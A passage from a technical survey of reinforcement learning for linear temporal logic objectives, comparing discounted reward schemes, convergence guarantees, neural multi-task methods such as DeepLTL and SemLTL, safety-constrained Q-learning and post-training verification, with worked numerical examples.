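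In practice, that probability can be too close to 1 for a learner to tell the difference. Hahn and colleagues built a 41-state model in which the robot makes a single decision. One action leads through a long series of accepting transitions to a dead end, and the other leads to success without any accepting transitions on the way. If the series has 20 transitions and ζ = 0.5, the failing action has a value of 1 − 0.5²⁰, or about 0.999999. For low values of ζ, Q-learning gave both actions the same value after 20,000 episodes, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. With a higher ζ it found the right action, and at ζ = 0.9999 it also correctly estimated the failing action's value as 0.

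The tests covered 21 models with 3 to 122 states, and a verification program confirmed the learned satisfaction probabilities. In 19 of the models, the best probability was 1. Every ζ works in theory in that case, so the tests give little evidence about how to choose ζ when the best probability is below 1.

### Why Q-learning can get stuck

When action a takes the robot from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning updates the value Q(s, a) in its table:

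Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)),

where α is the learning rate. To estimate the probability of reaching t, it must use γ = 1, which means no discounting. Suppose the robot is in a closed room without accepting transitions, and every value in the table starts at 1. All rewards in the room are 0, so each update replaces 1 with 1. Q-learning never discovers that the room is worthless.

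Starting from 0 solves this case but not every case. Suppose the robot at the entry of the example building can choose between rough, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and waiting, which leaves it where it is. A lucky streak may raise the value of rough to 0.95. The value of waiting then rises too, say to 0.9, because a robot that waits can still choose rough later. When the value of rough falls back to 0.8, the value of waiting stays at 0.9 because its update now depends only on itself, so the learned policy waits forever.

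For any γ below 1, the only consistent value for the closed room is 0, because x = γx has no other solution. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore discount at every step. A wrong value in the closed room can still shrink slowly, and with γ = 0.99999 and α = 0.1 it takes about 700,000 updates to halve.

### Two discount factors

In the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, the robot receives a reward of 1 − γ_B in each accepting state, and the algorithm multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. In every other state the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ. The score of a run s₀s₁s₂… is

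G = Σᵢ R(sᵢ) · Γ(s₀) · Γ(s₁) · … · Γ(sᵢ₋₁),

where R is the reward and Γ the discount factor of a state.

A discount factor has the same effect on expected rewards as a chance that the run ends, so the score equals the probability of winning a game that stops at random. In an accepting state, the game stops with probability 1 − γ_B, and the robot wins if it does. In any other state, the game stops with probability 1 − γ, and the robot loses if it does. If γ = 1, a run with n accepting visits scores 1 − γ_Bⁿ, as in the method of Hahn and colleagues with ζ = γ_B. However, the robot no longer has to wait for a rare reward of 1. With γ_B = 0.99, it receives 0.01 at every accepting visit.

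The robot must be much less likely to lose between two accepting visits than to win at one of them. If it visits an accepting state every 10 steps, its score v satisfies

v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · γ⁹ · v, so v = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γ⁹).

The table compares this robot with one that accepts at every step with probability ½ and otherwise never accepts, for γ_B = 0.99.

| γ | Always accepts, every 10 steps | Accepts at every step with probability ½, otherwise never |
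|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.5 |

When the two discount factors are equal, the score is close to the share of time the robot spends in accepting states. It then ranks the policies wrongly, as average rewards did.

To avoid this, Bozkurt and colleagues require that, as γ tends to 1,

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0.

The ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) is 0.001 for γ = 0.99999 and γ_B = 0.99. Setting 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ), for example, meets the condition. When the condition holds, every policy's expected score provably tends to its satisfaction probability. In a successful run, the chance of losing before the next win becomes negligible, so the score tends to 1. A failing run makes only finitely many accepting visits, and the reward for each tends to 0.

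Some versions of the scheme set γ to exactly 1, so more than one set of values can again be consistent. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* gives an example and shows that the correct solution has value 0 in every component where the robot stays forever without accepting. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) studies the same condition for step-by-step computation. When the policy is fixed, it is enough to start all values at 0, because the values inside such a component depend only on each other, so they stay at 0. Q-learning also changes its policy as it learns, so it can still make the mistake with "wait".

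### Why no fixed discount is safe

For any fixed γ_B, some failing runs have high scores. If the robot makes 200 accepting visits and then fails, it violates the formula but scores about 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.87. If the alternative is a route that leads to an endless patrol with probability 0.8 and to a dead end otherwise, that route scores about 0.8, so the learner will choose the policy that always fails.

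Raising γ_B to 0.999 lowers the failing policy's score to 0.18, but a policy that fails after 2,000 visits still scores 0.86. A higher γ_B also requires a higher γ. With γ_B = 0.999 and γ still at 0.99999, the score of a policy that accepts every ten steps falls from 0.991 to 0.92.

The value of γ can also be too low when the robot may have to wait a long time. Suppose the robot has to pass a door that opens with probability 0.00001 at each step, and can patrol safely beyond it. The robot eventually gets through with probability 1, but with γ = 0.99999 its score is only about ½.

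Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every MDP has a threshold γ′ such that, for any γ above it, the policy with the highest score also has the highest satisfaction probability. Their proof takes γ high enough that every policy's score is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, where d is the smallest non-zero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. Both d and the accuracy of the scores depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. This agrees with the theorem of Alur and colleagues that no discounted reward chosen in advance is right for all transition probabilities.

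The imperfect score can be more useful than the satisfaction probability. If the detour carries a risk of 0.002 per attempt, the patrol's satisfaction probability is 0 on both routes. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ close to 1, the detour scores about 0.71 and the direct route about 0.08. The learner therefore prefers the detour, where the robot lasts far longer, even though LTL cannot express that preference.

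### Two tests on a small grid

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with Q-learning on two grids of 20 cells. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. They set γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 and trained for 100,000 episodes.

The first task was (FG a ∨ FG b) ∧ G ¬c, which has the same form as the formula on which the Rabin reward failed. The robot had to settle in a safe cell marked a or b and avoid cells marked c. The LDBA had four states and the product had 80. On the shortest route, the robot entered an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. The learned policy took a longer route that succeeded with probability 1. The estimated probabilities were least accurate in two cells from which even the best policy succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were worse there because each run from those cells has an outcome of either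 0 or 1.

Episodes lasted 100 steps, so training took 10 million steps. With 20 cells and four actions, this is about 125,000 steps for each cell-action pair. With that many samples, a learned-model method could have estimated each transition probability to within about 0.004, by the error formula given earlier.

In the second task, a robot in a nursery had to alternate between checking on a baby and returning to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. When it tried to leave the baby, it hit the wall with probability 0.1 and woke the baby up. The robot then had to notify an adult. The formula has six parts, its LDBA has 47 states, and the product has 940. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, for a total of 100 million steps. Bozkurt and colleagues show the learned routes for the four automaton states that occurred most often. These routes fit the requirement, but they report no satisfaction probability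 for the whole policy.

*Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) extends the approach to several ranked objectives, with safety first, and to games in which an opponent controls part of the environment.

### Learning from fewer samples

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, change the scheme in two ways. The first change is a counter that records how many accepting visits the run has made, up to a maximum of K. The reward for a visit grows with the counter n:

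reward = U · n / K,

where U is the largest reward. After a visit with a positive reward, the discount factor is 1 minus that reward, as in the original scheme.

The counter reduces the score of runs that start well and then fail. In one of Shao and Kwiatkowska's test environments, the robot can enter a corridor with about ten accepting cells followed by a dead end. With a constant reward of 0.1, ten visits score 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. With U = 0.1 and K = 10, the first visit gives no reward, the second gives 0.01 and the tenth gives 0.09, for a total score of 0.37. A successful run soon reaches the maximum reward and still scores close to 1. Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that the optimal policy does not depend on the counter, so the table of action values can omit it.

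The second change, which they call counterfactual imagining, relies on the learner knowing the automaton. When the robot moves from the dock to the site, the algorithm can work out what the same move would have led to from every automaton state, and update all the corresponding values. With the four-state patrol automaton, each real step gives four updates instead of one. Learned-model methods get this benefit automatically, because they store transition counts for the robot alone.

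They tested the methods on three tasks with 100 training sessions each, and used PRISM to compute the exact satisfaction probability of each learned policy, which is a better test than looking at the learned values because those can be wrong. In one task, a robot on an icy 8-by-8 grid moved in the intended direction only one time in three. It had to keep returning to camp a or keep returning to camp b, and never fall into a hole. With counterfactual updates, it learned the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps. The methods of Bozkurt et al., Hahn et al. and Hasanbeig et al. had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps.

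In the largest task, an office with icy patches, the extra updates slowed each step but shortened training overall. The last column is calculated on the assumption that training ran at a constant speed.

| Method | Time for 6 million steps | Time to reach the optimal policy | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter only | 170.9 s | 96.8 s | about 3.4 million |
| Counterfactual updates only | 206.3 s | 70.2 s | about 2.0 million |
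| Both | 236.1 s | 27.5 s | about 0.7 million |

Shao and Kwiatkowska also give explicit rules for the parameters:

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D).

Here C is the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run settles, D is the expected number of non-accepting states that a successful run visits before it settles, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after it settles. In the corridor environment, C and D are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

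The rule for U is not strict enough, because it does not account for the gap between policies. Suppose one policy makes exactly 100 accepting visits and then fails, and another succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise fails at once. The rule gives U = 0.01. With a constant reward of 0.01, which their theorem allows, the failing policy scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63, which is higher than the other policy's score. With the growing reward and K = 10, it still scores 0.61. The condition of Hahn and colleagues avoids this error by requiring the credit given to failing runs to be smaller than the gap.

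For users who know only the number of states |S| and p_min, Shao and Kwiatkowska propose |S|/p_min as an upper bound for C and D, but this can be far too low. Suppose a robot has to pass ten doors in a row, gets through each with probability ½, and returns to the start whenever it fails. It needs about 1,024 attempts on average to pass all ten. If the start is accepting and a dead end lies behind the last door, C is about 1,024, but the proposed bound is 11/0.5 = 22.

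The experiments used U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 for all three tasks. For the icy grid, the paper's own bounds would have required U ≈ 0.005 and γ ≈ 0.99992, so they do not explain the good results there. In the corridor environment, learning failed with U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9, while the more cautious values U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm. When in doubt, a smaller U and a higher γ are therefore the safer choice, although a much higher γ may slow learning.

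Shao (2025) returns to the method in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, and tests it on the same three environments. According to the thesis, earlier methods with guarantees are still hard to use in practice because users do not know how to set the parameters and training takes too many samples.

### Two meanings of convergence

Bozkurt and colleagues state that a model-free algorithm with their rewards "is guaranteed to converge" to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability. Yet Le and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, present their 2024 result as the first proof that a learner can find optimal policies for LTL in the limit. Both statements are correct if one distinguishes learning an optimal policy for the discounted reward from learning one for the formula.

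For fixed γ and γ_B, Q-learning converges to the policy with the highest discounted score, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably. This policy is optimal for the formula only if γ is above the threshold γ′; otherwise, even endless training leads to the wrong policy. In the earlier example with γ_B = 0.99, Q-learning would converge to the policy that makes 200 visits and then fails, rather than the one with an 80 per cent chance of success. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a sufficient γ exists, but their algorithm does not find it.

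The discounted objective has a PAC guarantee, which Yang and colleagues proved with their test for PAC-learnability. No score exceeds 1, so everything after step H can change the score by at most γᴴ, where γ is the larger discount factor. This bound falls below 0.01 after about 460 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 460,000 for γ = 0.99999. As γ tends to 1, the score approaches the satisfaction probability, but the learner has to look further ahead and rarer transitions can affect the result. The number of samples needed for the guarantee therefore grows without limit.

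Yang and colleagues add that the same kind of proof works for the reward of Hahn and colleagues, but that cannot be right for the undiscounted version. For the requirement F goal in the two small MDPs of the impossibility proof, the probability of reaching t equals the probability of reaching the goal, so the impossibility proof also rules out a PAC guarantee for this reward.

Le and colleagues obtain an asymptotic guarantee for the formula itself by raising the discount factor during training. Their average-reward objective rewards the robot for following a routine that satisfies the formula. Because these routines are not known in advance, a reward machine records every transition the robot has seen and uses this record to identify routines that appear to satisfy the formula. If the robot departs from such a routine, it receives no reward until it discovers a new transition, which may change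 which routines appear to qualify. Early visits do not affect the long-run average.

The learner then works in rounds. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with

γ = 1 − 1/k, ε = 1/k and δ = 1/k².

The failure probabilities 1/k² add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, as in the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues. Once γ is high enough and ε low enough, every successful round returns a policy with both the highest possible average reward and the highest satisfaction probability.

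The reward machine can be enormous, because it needs a separate state for every set of transitions the robot may have seen. The first grid of Bozkurt and colleagues has 80 product states, four actions and up to three outcomes per action, so there are up to 960 transitions and 2⁹⁶⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹, possible sets. If the user knows in advance which transitions are possible, a machine about as large as the DRA is enough. Le and colleagues note that many of the PAC algorithms their method can call estimate the transition probabilities, so the result does not show that a model-free learner would be practical.

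Raising the discount factor in rounds could also work with the score of Bozkurt and colleagues in place of average rewards. A PAC algorithm would maximise that score in each round, with γ and γ_B both moving towards 1. The scores tend to the satisfaction probabilities and the number of memoryless policies is finite, so all but finitely many rounds would again return an optimal policy, without needing the enormous reward machine. When training stops, the user cannot tell with either reward whether γ has passed the threshold.

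## Neural networks for large and continuous systems

A table of action values needs an entry for every product state and action, so it cannot cover a vehicle whose position and speed vary continuously. A neural network with a fixed number of adjustable weights can replace the table. It computes a value or an action from the state, even for states that never occurred in training. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, proposed a model-free method for LTL in continuous state spaces, and claimed that skipping the model makes learning faster and more scalable. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) published a journal version under the same title.

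### A reward for each outstanding goal

Their method, logically constrained reinforcement learning, uses a variant of the LDBA with several accepting sets. This automaton accepts a run that visits every set infinitely often. The patrol GF dock ∧ GF site ∧ G ¬pit has two sets, one for the dock and one for the site. The program keeps a list of the sets the robot has not yet visited in the current round. A visit to a listed set earns a reward and removes that set from the list. When the list is empty, the program refills it with every set except the one just visited. A robot that stays at the dock therefore earns one reward and then nothing until it reaches the site.

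The algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor η only when it receives a reward. If each reward is 1 − η before discounting, a run with n rewards scores 1 − ηⁿ, as in the method of Hahn and colleagues, and one with infinitely many rewards scores 1.

Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the automaton's current state always determines the list, so the policy does not need the list as an input. This is wrong for the simplest automaton with these two sets, which records only the label it has just read. When the robot is back in the hall, that automaton is in the same state whether the robot came from the dock or from the site. A deterministic policy whose only inputs are the robot's location and the automaton's state therefore always sends the robot from the hall to the same destination. Adding the list to the state fixes this but makes the product larger.

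The main theorem is that for some η close enough to 1, the policy with the highest score also has the highest satisfaction probability. The 2019 paper states that its guarantees need a finite state space. The 2023 theorem is worded for any MDP, but its proof relies on a finite number of recurring sets of states, and the theorem can fail when the state space is infinite. Suppose a robot can load any amount of fuel before it sets out on an endless patrol but can never refuel. It could instead use a power rail, which works forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails at once. Every fuel policy eventually fails, yet for any η below 1, loading enough fuel gives a score close to 1, so the learner prefers fuel to the rail. A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so a high enough η rules this out.

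Even in a finite MDP, the user does not know how high η must be. The experiments used values between 0.9 and 0.99, which still give high scores to runs that earn many rewards and then fail.

The theorem also concerns the policy with the highest score, which training may not find. Q-learning with a table finds it in the limit under the conditions given earlier. In a continuous space, the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the network must generalise from nearby ones. An update for one state changes the values of others, including those used to compute the next update's target. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that convergence guarantees for such training are not well developed, and they do not estimate how far the resulting policies are from optimal.

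### What the early experiments show about scale

The largest finite test was a version of the game Pacman with 4,251,000 states, in which the player had to eat two pieces of food and avoid the ghosts. The model checker PRISM timed out. The learner finished after 180,000 episodes and about 62 hours on an ordinary computer, with an estimated satisfaction probability of 0.28. This shows that model-free learning can produce a policy for an MDP too large for PRISM. But the learner used Q-learning with a table, so the test is not evidence for neural networks, and without an exact answer we can't tell whether 0.28 is close to the best possible.

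The estimate may also be wrong. On a slippery grid with 400 states, where the robot had to visit four regions in order, the learner's average estimate of the probability of success was 0.735, while PRISM's exact maximum was 0.972. The learner's figure comes from its own values, not measured success rates, so the gap could come from poor policies or poor estimates. The reported learning rate of 0.9 may be part of the reason. If it stays that high, each update replaces nine tenths of the old value with the latest sample, and the values never settle when outcomes are random.

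Part of the evidence that the new method is faster comes from the 25-cell grid of Sadigh and colleagues, where it needed 50 iterations instead of 600. Some of this gain probably comes from the automaton, which has three states instead of six. A result on such a small grid is also weak evidence about large systems.

For continuous tasks, Hasanbeig and colleagues trained a separate network, or set of networks, for each automaton state. A single network that received the automaton state as an extra input had performed poorly. The tasks included controlling a Mars rover, keeping a cart moving between two zones while balancing a pole, and playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which took 400,000 episodes. The results table gives no estimated or exact satisfaction probability for the game or for any of the tasks with continuous actions.

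### One policy for many formulas

Training one network per automaton state produces a controller for only one formula. If a warehouse robot has to collect different items, the automaton changes and training starts again. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a single policy that can carry out formulas that were not used in training.

The network receives the robot's observations and a plan written as a reach-avoid sequence. Each step of the plan lists the labels to reach next and the labels to avoid until then. For the patrol, the plan is to reach the dock, then the site, and repeat, avoiding the pit at each step. The network turns each set of labels into a list of numbers that does not depend on the labels' order. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then combines the steps. It reads the plan backwards, so the next step comes last and has the most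 influence. Since the network cannot process an endless plan, the program gives it the loop repeated a fixed number of times.

Training needs no LTL formulas. Each episode has a random reach-avoid sequence, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for completing it and −1 for entering something it should avoid. The sequences start short and become longer and harder as the success rate improves.

When a user supplies a formula, the program translates it into an LDBA and lists every path from the current automaton state to an accepting cycle, each of which gives a reach-avoid sequence. A second network, trained together with the policy, estimates the value of each sequence from the robot's current position, and the policy follows the best one until the automaton changes state. An unseen formula is therefore a new combination of familiar steps. On a letter grid, the policy was trained on sequences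 of at most three steps but completed 98 per cent of tasks that required reaching 12 letters in order.

Jackermeier and Abate tested the method in three simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. ZoneEnv is a walled plane with coloured zones, where a robot controls its acceleration and steering continuously and senses the zones with simulated lidar. FlatWorld is a plane with overlapping coloured regions and eight directions of movement.

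They compared it with two earlier methods. LTL2Action feeds the formula to a network and simplifies the formula as the robot completes parts of it. GCRL-LTL learns to reach each label separately and searches the automaton for an order in which to visit them. All three methods trained for 15 million steps per environment. The table gives the range of success rates over tasks that end. Each rate is an average over five training sessions, with 500 test episodes per session.

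| Environment | Formulas | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 5 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.41–0.79 |
| ZoneEnv | 6 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.14–0.93 |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.07–1.00 |

Jackermeier and Abate also designed a task in which the robot had to consider safety when choosing a plan. In one arrangement of ZoneEnv, the robot could go to a green or a yellow zone, but a forbidden blue zone made green the more dangerous choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6 per cent of episodes, LTL2Action in 50.2 per cent and GCRL-LTL, which ignores the danger when it chooses a destination, in 9.2 per cent.

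### Rewarding speed over certainty

DeepLTL does not aim for the highest satisfaction probability. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in an accepting state and discounts every step by the same factor γ, because Jackermeier and Abate prefer policies that make progress quickly. Their own example shows the price. One action leads to a loop that visits an accepting state on every second step. Another leads, with probability 0.99, to a loop that accepts at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The discounted sums are

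1/(1 − γ²) for the safe action and 0.99/(1 − γ) for the risky one.

The risky action has the higher sum for every γ above about 0.01, and for γ close to 1 its sum is almost twice as large. The policy therefore accepts an avoidable 1 per cent risk of failure, much as policies trained on average rewards did in the counterexamples to the method of Sadigh and colleagues. Jackermeier and Abate describe a variant that discounts only at accepting states, but leave testing it to future work.

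The scores for endless tasks have a similar bias. For recurring goals, the measure is the average number of visits to accepting states per episode. A policy that completes ten rounds and then fails permanently therefore scores higher than one that completes four per episode and never fails, although only the second satisfies the formula. On GF blue ∧ GF green in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL averaged 4.16 completed rounds and GCRL-LTL 3.14. For FG blue, the measure is how long the robot stays in the zone after committing to stay, and DeepLTL averaged 563 steps and GCRL-LTL 266.

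### Reading the formula from the automaton state

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its paths before its first action, and the number of paths can grow factorially with the number of states. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a translation that labels every automaton state with formulas. One formula describes what the robot still has to do, and a second tracks the current round of any recurring goal. The program can work out the next state from these labels alone, so it builds only the states that the robot enters.

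Their system, SemLTL, turns the labels into numbers for the policy network. One is "trueness", the share of true/false combinations that make a formula true if its temporal parts are treated as independent statements. F site ∧ FG dock has a trueness of ¼, because both parts must be true. After the robot visits the site, only FG dock remains, with a trueness of ½. This increase signals progress to the policy. Other numbers are estimates of which labels will matter after the next goal, so that the robot can prepare for them. In total, the network receives 762 numbers about the task in LetterWorld and 138 in ZoneEnv.

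These numbers are only hints. F site ∧ G ¬site also has a trueness of ¼, although no run can satisfy it. A misleading hint can cause a bad action but not a false report of success, because the automaton still tracks the formula exactly.

Abate and colleagues trained for 20 million steps in LetterWorld and 300 million in a harder ZoneEnv with eight colours. Each observation consists of 637 numbers (7 · 7 · 13) in LetterWorld, and of 160 lidar readings (32 · 5) plus motion sensor readings in ZoneEnv. The table shows success rates on some of the tasks that end.

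| Tasks | Average automaton states | SemLTL | DeepLTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier test formulas | 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| LetterWorld, respond to triggers | 300 | 1.00 | no action within 600 s | 0.74 |
| LetterWorld, one letter forbidden throughout | 1,072 | 0.91 | no action within 600 s | 0.12 |
| ZoneEnv, earlier test formulas | 9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| ZoneEnv, changing zones to avoid | 83 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

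SemLTL handles much larger formulas than DeepLTL, but DeepLTL performs at least as well in ZoneEnv when it has time to plan. For formulas whose automata have 1,072 states, SemLTL built about seven states per episode on average.

LetterWorld is a weaker test of scale than it seems. Although its roughly 10³⁴ possible layouts are far too many for a table, each has only 49 cells, and its moves, as described, involve no chance. Combining a layout with an automaton of 1,072 states gives a product of about 53,000 states, which a planner with the map could search exhaustively. The network's advantage is that it reuses one policy for all layouts and formulas, but it fails in 9 per cent of the hardest episodes. ZoneEnv is a better test of scale because its states and actions are continuous.

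Abate and colleagues also keep ordinary discounting, which they found gives a better training signal. With their γ of 0.998 in ZoneEnv, a reward 2,300 steps away counts for about 1 per cent of an immediate one, so later events barely affect training. They tested ZoneEnv policies for 5,000 steps and again counted accepting visits. On the earlier recurring tasks, SemLTL averaged 18.7 visits and DeepLTL 14.5, but results varied between training runs by more than this difference.

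### Keeping safe while repeating a task

The learning methods described so far treat a safety violation as lost reward. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses a separate network for safety. Each automaton state determines which goals would make progress and which conditions the robot must maintain to avoid a dead end. One network estimates future reward, and the other estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on, where a negative margin means a violation. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated margin is above zero.

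Rewards are rare at first, so the method also learns from failures. If the robot misses its goal, the program relabels the run as if the place it reached had been the goal. Without this step, the average success rate on the tasks that end fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent.

The safety rule restricts only the expected margin, so it doesn't rule out violations. An action that leads to a margin of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 has an expected margin of 0.8, so the rule allows it despite the 10% chance of a violation. Manganaris and colleagues prove that their method converges, but only for finite numbers of states and actions. The proof also requires the safety discount factor to rise to 1, whereas the experiments capped it at 0.98. At that value, if the margin is +1 before a collision and −1 when it happens, the estimated margin is still slightly positive 35 steps before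 an unavoidable collision.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot with eight joints, training for 5 million steps per task. The four-legged robot started with walking skills that had taken another 50 million steps to learn. The hardest task was to keep visiting two goals in order without ever entering a forbidden region. The method's success rates on the three systems were 62.5, 82.5 and 77.5 per cent respectively, while two earlier methods failed every time. But to count as a success, the robot only had to stay safe and complete at least one loop in a 1,000-step episode. The method also requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle requirements such as FG dock.

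In the same paper's robot trial, a simulated industrial arm had to reach three points in a storage cabinet in order without touching the wall or table, and it succeeded in all 16 test runs. The researchers then ran the policy on the real arm but do not say how many times. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly and the task ended at the third point, so the trial provides little evidence about inaccurate models or recurring goals.

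### What a hundred successes prove

Suppose a trained policy succeeds in all of 100 independent test episodes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

At 95 per cent confidence, the policy may still fail in up to about 3 per cent of such episodes. This upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n after n episodes without a failure, and it is 17 per cent for the 16 simulated runs of the arm.

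The calculation applies only to episodes of the same length. If each episode covers ten rounds of a patrol and every round carries a 0.0001 risk of falling into the pit, a robot passes all 100 tests with probability about 0.9, but its probability of patrolling forever is zero. The risk may also rise with time. A robot whose battery lasts 1,200 steps can pass any number of 1,000-step tests and fail every run longer than 1,200 steps.

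Averages over several training sessions also need careful reading, because each session produces a different policy. On one of the tasks that end, Manganaris and colleagues report a success rate of 60 per cent for the point mass, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five sessions. These figures are possible only if three policies succeeded in every test and two failed in every test, so no single policy had a success rate of 60 per cent. A user should therefore test the particular policy that the robot will run and, if it was chosen as the best of several, test it again on new episodes.

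### Checking a policy after training

Once training stops, the system under the policy's control is a Markov chain. Statistical model checking runs this chain many times and counts the runs that satisfy the temporal logic formula. By the error formula given earlier, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the success probability to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the state space or the network. The method requires a system or simulator to run, but no transition probabilities. If it uses a simulator, the result holds for the simulator.

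The method needs a formula that can be judged true or false on each run within a limited time. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that statistical checking of requirements without a time limit works for only a few kinds of specification. For an endless task, both statistical guarantees and learning need extra knowledge, such as a bound on p_min.

Given a finite model, a model checker such as PRISM can compute the exact probability that the policy satisfies the specification, including for endless tasks. Shao and Kwiatkowska checked their learned policies this way. The checker needs transition probabilities only for the states that the policy can reach, so it may succeed on a system that is too large for synthesis. It can also find rare failures that test runs missed.

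A continuous system first needs a finite abstraction. Hasanbeig and colleagues list three tools that build one (FAUST², StocHy and AMYTISS), all of which require a model of the system's dynamics. A neural policy may choose different actions at different points in the same cell of the abstraction, so the bounds on each transition must cover all of those actions. Smaller cells give tighter bounds, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables.

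## A direct comparison on the same tasks

Researchers have tested most of the learning methods described so far on different tasks, so their sample counts do not show whether storing a model speeds up learning. Hau and Abate trained a learned-model method and a model-free baseline, the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, on the same six tasks.

### Planning with a belief about the model

On a grid, Hau and Abate's method stores its belief about the possible models as counts. Suppose the robot at the entry of the example building starts with a count of 1 for each outcome of the action careful. It then tries the action ten times, reaching the dock six times, staying at the entry three times and falling into the pit once. The counts are now 7, 4 and 2, so on average the belief gives the dock a probability of 7/13, or about 0.54. Models drawn from the belief vary around this average, so one might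 give the dock 0.45 and another 0.65. The variation shrinks as the robot gathers more data.

An ideal planner would also work out how each future observation would change its belief, so that it could value an action for what the robot would learn from it. There are too many possible future beliefs to calculate this exactly. Guez, Silver and Dayan approximated it with a tree search in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), and Hau and Abate add the automaton's state to this search.

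Before each real step, the algorithm simulates many possible futures. For each one, it draws a model from the belief and follows a path through the tree, favouring actions that have earned high rewards or that few earlier simulations have tried. The sampled model supplies the robot's next state, and that state's label determines the automaton's next state. If the automaton can no longer accept, the simulation stops with a value of 0. When the path reaches a new node, the algorithm estimates the remaining reward. On the grid, it follows a policy that ordinary Q-learning learned from the same real experience to get this estimate. After the last simulation, the robot takes the action with the highest average reward and updates its belief with the result.

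The learned-model method therefore contains a Q-learner, and the comparison tests what the belief and the tree search add to it. The automaton's state is essential to the search. When Hau and Abate left the state out and trained for the same number of episodes, the success rate on a task with three goals in sequence fell from 99.8 to 7.8 per cent, because the planner had no record of whether the robot had already visited the first goal.

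### The six tasks

Four tasks take place on a slippery 10-by-10 grid with four actions. The other two use Cartpole, a simulated cart that moves left or right to balance a pole. Cartpole's states are continuous, so counts are impractical. The belief is instead a set of probabilities, one for each of several neural networks that predict the next state, and a network's probability rises when it predicts well.

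| Task | Result, learned model | Result, model-free | Episodes, learned model | Episodes, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: F g₁ | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 | 200 |
| Grid: F(g₁ ∧ XF g₂) ∧ G ¬a | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 | 125 |
| Grid: F(g₁ ∧ XF(g₂ ∧ XF g₃)) | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 | 125 |
| Grid: GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂ | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 | 400 |
| Cartpole: G up ∧ G ¬a | 200 visits | 200 visits | 180 | 250 |
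| Cartpole: G up ∧ GF g₁ ∧ G ¬a | 100% | 100% | 160 | 220 |

The percentages are success rates in testing, and the last two columns give the number of training episodes until convergence. The learned-model method needed 25 to 40 per cent fewer episodes on five tasks and the same number on the simplest. The final success rates were close, although on the second task the model-free policy failed about five times as often as the learned-model policy (3.2 against 0.6 per cent).

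Hau and Abate do not define convergence or say how many training sessions they averaged. Reaching one goal took 200 episodes while reaching three in order took 75, so the counts must depend on more than the length of the task, perhaps on the positions of the goals or the stopping rule. The 100 per cent on the last task should also be interpreted cautiously, because no finite test can confirm that the cart will keep returning to g₁ forever.

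### How much the reward explains

Both methods reward the robot for visiting accepting sets that it has not yet visited in the current round. Hau and Abate's method adds reward shaping, which gives a smaller reward for progress towards acceptance. The shaped reward is

R + γ · Φ(new state) − Φ(old state),

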